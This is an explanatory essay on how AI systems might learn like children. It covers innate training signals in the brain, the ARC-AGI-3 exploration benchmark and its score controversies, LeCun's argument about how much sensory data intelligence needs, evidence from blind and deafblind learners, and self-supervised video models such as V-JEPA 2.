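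When a child touches a hot stove, the Steering Subsystem responds to the pain with fear, and it needs no concept of a stove to do so. The assessor for fear has inputs from many cortical neurons. Connections from neurons that are active when the child sees the stove help it predict the fear, so they survive, while unhelpful connections weaken. After that, the sight of a stove can trigger the reaction before any pain. The innate reaction supplies the right answer during training, so nobody has to label the neurons that represent stoves. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these assessors, for reactions from goosebumps to laughter.

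Byrnes sorts the drives that a designer could put into an AGI's steering system into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Would developers include them by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for general intelligence | Perhaps curiosity, and a tendency to attend to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Affection, guilt, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | No |
| Drives unlike any in nature | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes |

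Byrnes places social instincts in the second class because people whose social instincts differ greatly from the average can still be highly intelligent. This is a good argument that AGI does not need typical human social instincts, though it does not show that a mind could develop with no social drives. He expects developers to leave out the second class because nobody knows how the brain implements it, and he considers the likely result dangerous.

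He is less certain what belongs in the first class, and puts a question mark after every example. He thinks curiosity alone would be too undirected, since a curious system might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns' brainstems partly protect them from this by directing their attention to faces and speech. He suggests that a machine's version could be very simple, since making a system attend to language would require only a program that can tell whether a sound is speech.

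### How much evidence there is for the theory

Marblestone divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two, while the third "remains deeply underexplored". He believes the brain contains many specialised training signals that evolution refined, and that AI could learn from them.

His best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises its own thousands of times. As Marblestone describes the research, certain dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward depends on both a learned song and the company the bird is in, so a fixed rule applied to the sound alone could not produce it. This shows that a brain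 can build a reward from learned material, but Thought Assessors may not be what produces it, because birds could have evolved a circuit just for comparing songs.

Other findings fit the theory but are weak tests of it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to have many separate training signals. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if detailed instructions evolved there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types even if none of them sent training signals to the cortex.

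A small demonstration also showed that a simple innate signal can teach a complicated concept. In a 2012 computer model, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave a simulated infant a detector that noticed when one object set another in motion and labelled the likely cause as a hand. Together with an innate preference for faces, this was enough for the model to start learning where people are looking, because people tend to look at their hands.

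Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory is incomplete both as biology and as an algorithm. He thinks testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. His claim about AI also needs qualification, because developers now put a great deal of work into training signals such as verifiers, rubrics and rewards for partial progress. But nearly all of these signals measure progress on a task that someone has already set. Far fewer direct a learner's attention before there is a task, as Marblestone's examples mostly do.

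### Switching between watching and acting

A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, watch another child use it, or ask an adult. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that current AI lacks this ability to choose how to learn. Engineers collect the data, decide when to switch from prediction to reinforcement learning, and adjust the training method when results are poor. The paper proposes a three-part architecture that would take over these jobs.

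System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining. It finds patterns and predicts what will happen next, but it cannot choose its data and has trouble distinguishing causation from correlation. System B learns by acting and seeing the results, as in reinforcement learning. It can test causes, but needs a lot of practice. System A could give B a compact description of the surroundings, predictions of what each action would do, and intrinsic rewards based on A's prediction errors. System B could supply A with better data, for instance by turning a camera towards something A could not yet predict.

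System M is the controller that switches between systems A and B. It monitors a few signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and, in a robot, remaining energy, and opens or closes the connections between A, B and a memory of past events. It does not process images or choose movements itself. If the system's predictions about a toy were poor, M could have B handle the toy and send the results to A. If B kept failing, M could direct attention to someone who knew how the toy worked. During rest, M could disconnect the senses and train A and B on stored memories.

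Dupoux and colleagues propose that M should be fixed from the start, much like Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks that a competent researcher might be able to write an adequate steering system by hand, possibly after only a few attempts. Dupoux and colleagues would instead search for the controller and the starting weights by simulated evolution:

best design = the design whose learners perform best over a whole simulated lifetime

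In an inner loop, A and B learn during one lifetime under a fixed M. An outer loop then changes the design and tries again. But each lifetime counts as only one result, and according to the paper, the search would take millions of lifetimes. Even if every simulated learner were as efficient as a child and needed just 100 million words, a million lifetimes would take 100 trillion words, about nine times as many as Llama 3's training text, not counting images and movement.

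The paper calls its architecture a blueprint and reports no experiments with it. Researchers have built some of the components separately. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, combines learned predictions with planning, but engineers still decide how it trains. The paper makes a strong case that human experts currently do System M's work. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a machine to learn unaided, but it would prevent AGI only if experts could not keep doing that work or a trained model could not learn it.

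### ARC-AGI-3 and exploration without instructions

Byrnes thinks a system that knows nothing needs an innate curiosity drive to start it off, but that developers could probably switch the drive off later. Without it, a knowledgeable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for new information, because it had learned from experience that this works.

Language models may not need the drive even at the start. A model in pretraining does not choose what to read, so it cannot get stuck on clouds or static, and its developer has already selected text about things people care about. The text also describes people experimenting, checking guesses and changing their minds. Pretraining may therefore provide the early guidance that Byrnes attributes to innate drives, along with many examples of exploration to imitate.

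ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether a system can explore unaided. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five action keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. There are no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. A model's prompt states only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The games use no words or familiar symbols. Random play should complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

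The score for each level compares the model's number of actions with that of a good human player:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The calculation limits the ratio to 1.15, so one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. If a person needs 20 actions and the model uses 20 to explore and another 20 to carry out its plan, the model scores 25 percent. The test therefore rewards finding out just enough to win, and an agent that kept looking for novelty would do badly. Official runs stop at about five times the typical human number of actions, where a completed level scores roughly 4 percent. Scores below 1 percent thus mean that a model finished very few levels.

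People can solve all the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one completed it at first sight. Many games had six or more successful players, but the benchmark does not require everyone to succeed.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, according to ARC Prize results reported in a blog post by ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Scores then rose quickly.

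| Model | Score on the official test (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

Astra also scored much higher, 99.9 percent, on the same day in September, when ARC Prize tested it with a different harness. With the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from an adapter that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, both on the standard harness.

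The higher figure is still informative because the adapter does not tell the model how to play. Many of Astra's failures on the standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of its earlier reasoning. On the cases both versions solved, the adapter also used 49 percent fewer tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. For models that can already reason this well, memory seems to have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of curiosity.

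Another very high score deserves less weight. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness. ARC Prize does not normally verify such results, and it warns that harnesses built with knowledge of the public games may fail on new ones. In its own tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

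Astra's results are strong evidence that a system can explore well without a curiosity reward at the time. Its weights do not change during the game, and it gets no reward for novelty. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. RND needed more than a year of play to learn one game. Astra's advantage comes from what it had learned beforehand, as Byrnes would expect if curiosity had become a strategy.

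It is less clear from the results how Astra acquired this strategy. OpenAI has not published its full training recipe, which could have included rewards for exploration or practice on similar games. ARC Prize has reason to watch for such practice. When it tested Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark in the series, the model used the correct number-to-colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that it had trained on such puzzles. ARC Prize keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but Astra could still have had extensive practice at exploring games in general.

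ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the hardest part of what curiosity does for people, which is choosing what to investigate, as a scientist does, without knowing whether there is anything to find. Every game has a way to win, starts with an easy level and takes a person about 20 minutes at most. Astra had to work out what winning meant, but it knew that something counted as winning. Developers can ask a model to look for promising questions, and it may do so well, but the benchmark does not measure this. So a designed curiosity drive no longer seems necessary for exploring a new situation with a given purpose. It may still be useful for a machine that has to learn from scratch, without human text, or find its own purposes over many years.

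Some failures on ARC-AGI-3 also began with misreading the screen, before exploration could help. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent, built from a language model, that chose actions to resolve its own uncertainties and had no curiosity bonus. The first version completed two levels of one game. The second version followed a study plan and completed no levels, even though another model judged after about 32 actions that it had learned everything on the plan. It had misread what changed between one screen and the next, and had built a consistent but false theory of the game from those mistakes.

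## How much sensory input intelligence needs

Arjmandi's agent failed because it misread what was on the screen. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, thinks language models have a more general weakness because they learn about the world mainly from text, which leaves most of it out. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds models meant to learn about the physical world from video. In his best-known argument, he compares the data that reaches a small child's brain through the eyes with the text used to train a language model.

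### A four-year-old and a text corpus

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the total is

57,600,000 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At a conference in Paris, LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person about 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes his conclusion: "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

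His figure of 10¹⁴ bytes is about right for one large training set but probably too low for all public text. At roughly four bytes each, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens would come to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, ten times the child's total.

The comparison used to favour the child much more. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, the child receives 10¹⁵ bytes at 20 megabytes a second and the text contains only 2 × 10¹³, a ratio of 50 to 1. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the assumptions behind the higher rate: two eyes, a million nerve fibres in each, and 10 bytes a second per fibre. LeCun's total for vision has since fallen tenfold and his total for text has risen fivefold, so the ratio is now about 1 to 1. If the two totals are equal, the argument against text has to rest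 on what the bytes contain rather than how many there are.

### What the bytes contain

The amount of visual data depends heavily on where one measures it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million, because circuits in the retina have already compressed the signal. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that another team recorded from a guinea pig's retina and scaled the result up to a human eye, getting about 10 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on information at only about 10 bits a second.

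| Where the information is measured | Bytes per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells, both eyes | 400 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, upper limit | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from a guinea pig | 2.5 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Xie and Alanwar |
| Human behaviour | 1.25 | 7.2 × 10⁷ | Zheng and Meister |

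The last figure can be estimated from typing speed. An expert typist produces two words a second, with about five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. People who memorise shuffled packs of cards or solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded process information at similar rates. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

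The 72-megabyte figure does not show that this much data could replace a child's eyesight. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so it ignores how hard the typist presses each key. Xie and Alanwar cite an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system.

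A learner may also need a lot of input to find a few useful bits. Zheng and Meister describe kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to match. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only about 2 bits (log₂(180 ÷ 40)). But a kitten could not have known from a single image that the stripes would always be vertical.

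What we see from one moment to the next is also highly redundant. While a child watches a cat cross the kitchen for ten seconds, her eyes deliver about 20 megabytes, and most of that data repeats the same view of the cupboards. LeCun replies, in Le's summary, that a system needs redundancy if it learns by predicting one part of its data from another. This is right up to a point, but a picture that never changes is completely redundant and teaches nothing after the first look, so a count of bytes does not measure how much a learner could still learn to predict.

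Some repetition seems useful. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) tracked eight common kinds of object in head-camera recordings of 87 infant mealtimes. Infants repeatedly saw the same few objects, with occasional views of others. Small training sets with this uneven mixture helped artificial networks recognise new examples. A child's 10¹⁴ bytes may therefore be better teaching material than the same number of bytes of unrelated photographs, a difference that bandwidth calculations cannot measure.

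### People who lack a sense

People born blind plainly develop intelligence, so it cannot require that much vision. For the other senses, Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s of a million bits a second for touch and 100,000 each for hearing and smell. Over 16,000 hours, these add up to about 9 × 10¹² bytes, less than a tenth of LeCun's total for vision. The figures are rough, and nobody has produced a modern estimate for touch as a whole.

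Blind people also learn a lot about things they cannot see. According to *Consensus Paper*, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted adults share an understanding of why objects have the colours they do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that the two groups agree more about bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour has no function. This makes sense if the knowledge comes from conversation, since people have a reason to mention the colour of a stop sign.

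Detail is harder to acquire this way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not sort them by colour. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly, so language seems to pass on even this odd association to some degree.

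*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared the brain responses of 21 blind and 22 sighted people to several types of verb, including verbs of light such as "sparkle". A region of the left temporal lobe responded similarly in both groups, and its activity distinguished the types of verb about equally well. The brain can evidently organise such meanings without sight, although blind people may not imagine a sparkle as sighted people do.

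Delayed access to language may limit vocabulary more broadly than blindness does. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* found that blind toddlers were less likely than sighted ones to say highly visual words, but no less likely to say abstract or auditory words. Deaf toddlers learning spoken language were less likely than hearing ones to say auditory, visual and especially abstract words. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was partly due to late access to language.

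Touch can replace much of what sight teaches about space. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, blind adults felt sets of shapes to find the odd one out. They tended to have trouble with the same shapes that sighted adults had found hard by eye (R² = 0.54 over 11 shapes). Xie and Alanwar mention an experiment in which blind people learned to see through a camera whose image was projected onto the skin of their backs.

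### Touch and a patient teacher

Deafblind education is a more severe test. Laura Bridgman, an American who lost her sight and hearing at two, began lessons in Boston in 1837. Her teacher, Samuel Gridley Howe, put labels with raised letters on keys, spoons and other objects. She learned to match loose labels to the right objects, then to assemble the words from separate letters. Howe thought that she was only imitating him at first and took weeks to realise she could use the letters to communicate.

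In 1887 Anne Sullivan began spelling words into the palm of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Keller realized that the words named things when Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. She went on to write books and earn a university degree.

Finger spelling delivers only a few letters a second. A teacher can partly make up for this by spelling each word when the thing it names is present. An infant who overhears conversation gets many more words, but has to work out what most of them refer to.

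Bridgman and Keller show that a person can reach a high intellectual level on very little sensory data. They are weaker evidence about someone deafblind from birth, because both could see and hear for at least their first 19 months. They are also famous because their education succeeded so well, so their cases may not be typical. Nor do they show that no sensory data is needed, since Keller could feel the water, whereas a model trained only on text has had only descriptions of it.

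### Words defined by other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. He proposed connecting some symbols directly to the senses and building the rest from those. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

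In Xie and Alanwar's account of the later debate, Bender and Koller restated the problem for language models, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Merrill and colleagues proved that assertions in text can be enough for a system to imitate meaning when each expression always has the same value. When the value depends on context, as with "here" or "yesterday", there may be no algorithm that can imitate it.

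The main reply is that people wrote text about a shared world, so relations between words reflect relations between things. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which a system can learn from text.

Text might teach a model how colours are arranged relative to one another, and a few observed examples could then connect that arrangement to what a camera records. Similarly, someone given only the distances between a hundred towns, labelled with code numbers, could draw a map of them without knowing which way was north or whether the drawing was a mirror image. Identifying three towns that do not lie in a line would settle both questions and fix the real location of every other town.

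Colour has been a popular test of this idea because scientists can measure it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) took the names that people gave to 330 colour chips and compared how text-trained models arranged the names with how the chips lie in a colour space where distance matches perceived difference. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

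*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) extended the test to almost a million colour descriptions. The match held for simple names but dropped considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions. In 2024 Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were, and their ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick had already found in 2022 that the largest GPT-3 model, given a few examples in its prompt, could place some colours and directions it had not been shown. These results support the map argument for simple perceptual qualities, which people discuss often and which vary along only a few dimensions. The shape of a face would be much harder to recover from text.

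Another experiment, cited by Xie and Alanwar, measured structure in raw sensory data. Researchers used a language model trained primarily on text to compress photographs and speech, which it could compress well only if it predicted them well.

| Data | Language model (percent of original size) | Standard method (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of photographs | 43.4 | 58.5 (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4 | 30.3 (FLAC) |

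The model's advantage is impressive, but it probably reflects pattern-finding more than perceptual knowledge. A model can detect that neighbouring values in a file tend to be similar without recognising that the file shows a dog. The sizes also leave out the model itself, which is far larger than a PNG program.

LeCun's requirement is less strict than his slogan about text suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. By that standard, a model that practises programming has some grounding, because it can run a program and observe a crash. It can then connect the word "crash" to an event as well as to related words like "bug", but programming won't provide that kind of grounding for a word like "slippery".

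### Learning words from a child's camera

A more direct way to study grounding is to train a network on what a child has seen and heard. In the SAYCam project, three infants wore head cameras for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) gives the total recording time as 478 hours. An early study, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), trained networks on the video without labels. The networks learned visual features that a simple classifier could use to sort frames into 26 categories of everyday things.

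In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Vong and colleagues trained a model on words as well as video. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child, about 1 percent of the child's waking life over the recording period, with no labels showing which object a word referred to. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for what someone was saying at that moment. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and the words had occurred together, and less similar if they came from different moments.

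In the test, the system was given a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture out of four from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent. When the pictures were clean photographs of objects the child had never seen, the new system's accuracy fell to about 35 percent.

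This is good evidence that a learner can begin to attach nouns to objects with no innate knowledge of language. But people had transcribed the speech into separate words for the system, which is help that infants lack. It also learned little about verbs, grammar or what the objects were for. It generalised the word "ball" far less well than two-year-olds do, and its fall in accuracy on new photographs suggests that much of its knowledge was specific to one household.

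The BabyView project has collected more and better recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes the dataset as containing more than 800 hours from 31 children. Long and colleagues, who built the dataset, found that models trained on it improved with more hours but did worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision.

One reason is that everyday speech often doesn't describe what a child is seeing. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examined 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 of these children. People named an object while it was in the child's view relatively rarely, compared with the datasets that developers normally use. The automatic transcripts also had about one error for every three words, which would make learning from them even harder. Children cope anyway, presumably because they can follow someone's gaze, pick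 up the object and remember it when someone mentions it later.

None of these studies has tested LeCun's claim at full scale. The 61 hours amount to 0.4 percent of the waking time he estimates for a four-year-old, and all of BabyView amounts to about 5 percent, spread over 31 children. The poor results so far may be due to too little data, a bad learning method or the use of recordings, which cannot respond to the learner.

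### Which abilities need rich senses

Evidence from blind and deafblind people strongly suggests that sight is not necessary for becoming intelligent, though it can still be necessary for a particular job. For example, a blind person can be an excellent mathematician but cannot read an X-ray.

| Ability | Evidence | Are rich senses necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Language, mathematics, abstract reasoning | Blind people and some deafblind people excel at them | No |
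| General facts about appearance | Blind people learn many from conversation, and text-trained models recover some | No |
| Fine comparisons of appearance | Blind and sighted people differ over bears and cows | Often |
| Understanding of shape and space | Blind people acquire it through touch | Some spatial sense helps, but it need not be sight |
| Interpreting a new image or sound | A description works only if someone else has perceived it | Yes |
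| Skilled movement | The body needs rapid feedback | Yes |

Zheng and Meister illustrate the boundary with devices for blind people. Companies spent decades developing retinal implants, but every patient remained legally blind. A device that describes the scene aloud is often more useful, because a person needs only a few facts at a time, such as where the door is. But the computer has to process the scene to choose those facts, so it does the visual work in the person's place. A description would also arrive too late to help anyone catch a falling glass.

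LeCun's favourite examples of what AI cannot do, domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, belong in the last two rows of the table. These examples support his view of physical skill better than his claim about human-level intelligence, unless intelligence is defined to include such skill. For intellectual work, the more serious problem is probably that writers leave out facts because their readers can see them. A model trained on text may be as uncertain about bears and cows as the blind participants were. More text of the same sort would still omit many such facts, but pictures could supply some of them directly.

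## Learning from images and video

Many language models now accept pictures and some accept video, so developers can show them some of what writers leave out. But video takes up far more space than text.

### From pixels to tokens

A model can process a picture much as it processes a sentence, once a program has cut the picture into square patches. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes a set-up for V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, in which each frame is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, giving 196 patches per frame. A patch has 256 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so it is 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by learned weights to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and adds a code for the patch's position. The result is a visual token. In a model that also processes text, words become vectors of the same length,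 so the network can relate a patch showing a dog to the word "dog".

An hour of video at one frame a second comes to

196 × 3,600 = 705,600 tokens

which would take up most of a context of a million tokens. At 24 frames a second, as in a film, it would be 17 million. A high-definition frame also has about 41 times as many patches as the small one in this example.

As with long text, the computation needed for images and video grows faster than the number of tokens. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) estimate in *V-JEPA 2* that training their largest model entirely on 64-frame clips, at 384 by 384 pixels, would take one graphics chip about 60 years. They trained mostly on short, low-resolution clips and switched to longer, higher-resolution ones near the end, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4.

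Developers save tokens by shrinking frames, skipping frames or merging neighbouring patches. Merging every block of four patches into one would reduce the hour of video to 176,400 tokens. But shrinking a high-definition frame to 224 pixels across leaves a 16-pixel letter about two pixels high. At one frame a second, a wink that lasts 0.3 seconds falls between frames 70 percent of the time. The system usually discards this detail before it processes the question, although the question determines which details are safe to discard. A model may describe a street well from a shrunken picture but be unable to read a licence plate in it.

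### Where models still see badly

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, none of which required specialist knowledge to answer. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models they tested, but it answered only 65.6 percent of the questions correctly, even with three tries at each. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a few months older.

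| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol (percent) | GPT-6 Astra (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 62 | 90 |
| Following a line | 28 | 84 |
| Recognising contours | 25 | 69 |
| Judging direction from another viewpoint | 23 | 57 |
| Reading the content of text | 17 | 45 |
| Counting | 11 | 28 |
| All questions | 37 | 66 |

Some of the mistakes suggest that a model's expectations override what is in the picture. A comic-book bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", which Astra read three times as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". Asked to count the rings of a particular colour, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, when there were 106. Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy, so these scores do not show how often models misread ordinary pictures. People could also zoom in, but Astra received the pictures at full resolution, so its mistakes cannot be explained by the pictures being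 shrunk before input.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on the kinds of things people infer from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1 percent of the 522 questions correctly. The best of 25 models was again Astra, which scored 53.6 percent, and only 6.6 percent without the pictures. Models scored an average of 7.3 points lower on video than on still images, and 23 of the 25 did worse on video. The reviewers had dropped any question on which they disagreed, which favours people, but this could hardly explain a gap of about 40 points.

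Guo and colleagues also classified 8,573 failed attempts. They attributed 53 percent to misperceiving something visible, 41 percent to missing something implied, and only 5 percent to reasoning badly from the right facts. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to help much unless the model also processes the image again. Tools for manipulating the image narrowed the gap between models and people but did not close it.

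Both tests show large gaps, but models have improved quickly. In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues reported in *BabyVision* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 percent on simple visual puzzles, compared with 94.1 percent for adults, and did worse than six-year-olds. It solved only 13 percent of the puzzles that required following lines through a tangle. Astra's 84 percent on a similar skill comes from different questions, with three tries allowed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the difference is probably real. Counting has improved much less. Poor counting would rule a model out for checking stock on a shelf, but it matters less in office software, where agents already click accurately and fail mainly for other reasons.

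### Two ways to learn from unlabelled video

Most video has no labels describing what is happening, so the training signal has to come from the video itself, as it does with text. The usual method is to hide part of a clip and train the model to predict it.

A model can be trained to predict the missing pixels in an image or video. The error is easy to calculate because the original pixels are available, but much of it may come from details that nobody could predict. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling across a lawn, and each frame is divided into 196 patches, of which the ball covers 2 and grass covers 150. The ball's path is predictable, but most of the error comes from the grass, because nobody could predict the exact position of each blade. A model that has to give one best guess will average the possibilities and produce a green blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing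 one plausible version, but they still use computation to draw the grass.

LeCun favours predicting an abstract representation instead, which *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. V-JEPA 2 is a good example. The training program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each spanning two frames, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a vector. A second network, the predictor, takes these vectors and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts a vector for each missing block. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to supply the target vectors. For each missing block,

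error = |predicted vector − target vector|

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) and the target is (0.8, 0.1), the error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The target vectors do not have to describe every blade of grass, so the encoder can leave out what it cannot predict. But if it gave every block the same vector, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, the training program sets the copy's weights to a moving average of the encoder's weights instead of adjusting them to reduce the error, so the targets change slowly. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) replaces the copy with a separately trained network that stays fixed, and reports better accuracy for the same amount of computation.

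Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. They then left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on for each test. On a test of recognising movements, it scored 77.3 percent, while DINOv2, a strong model trained on still images, scored 50.7. When predicting what a cook in a kitchen video would do one second later, it included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system. It was less accurate when predicting further ahead. Training on more video of a similar kind may not help much. In one comparison, raising the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million improved average accuracy on six tests by only one percentage point.

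V-JEPA 2 also discarded too much, capturing what was happening in a clip but not exactly where things were. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) traced this to the training error, which covered only the missing blocks. The vectors for visible blocks therefore did not have to describe their own part of the picture, and the network could use them to store information about the whole scene. When the researchers included visible blocks in the error, a score for outlining objects rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but accuracy at recognising movements fell from 72.8 to 62.5 percent. Applying the error at several layers of the network recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With more images and a larger model as well, the outlining score reached 47.9 and movement recognition 77.7 percent. Whether predicting representations keeps the right details therefore depends on how the designers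 define the error.

### Finding the missing actions

To plan, a system has to predict the results of different actions. Ordinary video is a poor source for learning to do this because it shows results but seldom records the actions that caused them. A video of someone opening a jar shows the lid turning but not how hard the person gripped it, and a recording of a computer game shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed.

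One solution is to add a small amount of video from a machine that records its own position. Assran and colleagues used 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and calculated each action as

action = arm's state in the next frame − arm's state in this frame

The robot's state consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in state between frames, such as the gripper moving 5 centimetres to the left. The researchers froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor to predict the next frame's representation from the current frame and an action. The recordings included failed attempts, which are also useful because a dropped cup still shows what an action does.

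When nobody has recorded the machine's state, a model can infer a hidden, or latent, action. One network turns the frames before and after a change into a short code. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. A short enough code cannot contain a copy of the later frame, so it has to describe the change. In a game where a character can only move left, move right or jump, three codes might be enough. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) names LAPO and AdaWorld as examples. Someone still has to match the codes to real buttons, which may take a few labelled examples. A code can also describe changes that the character did not cause, such as a passing cloud.

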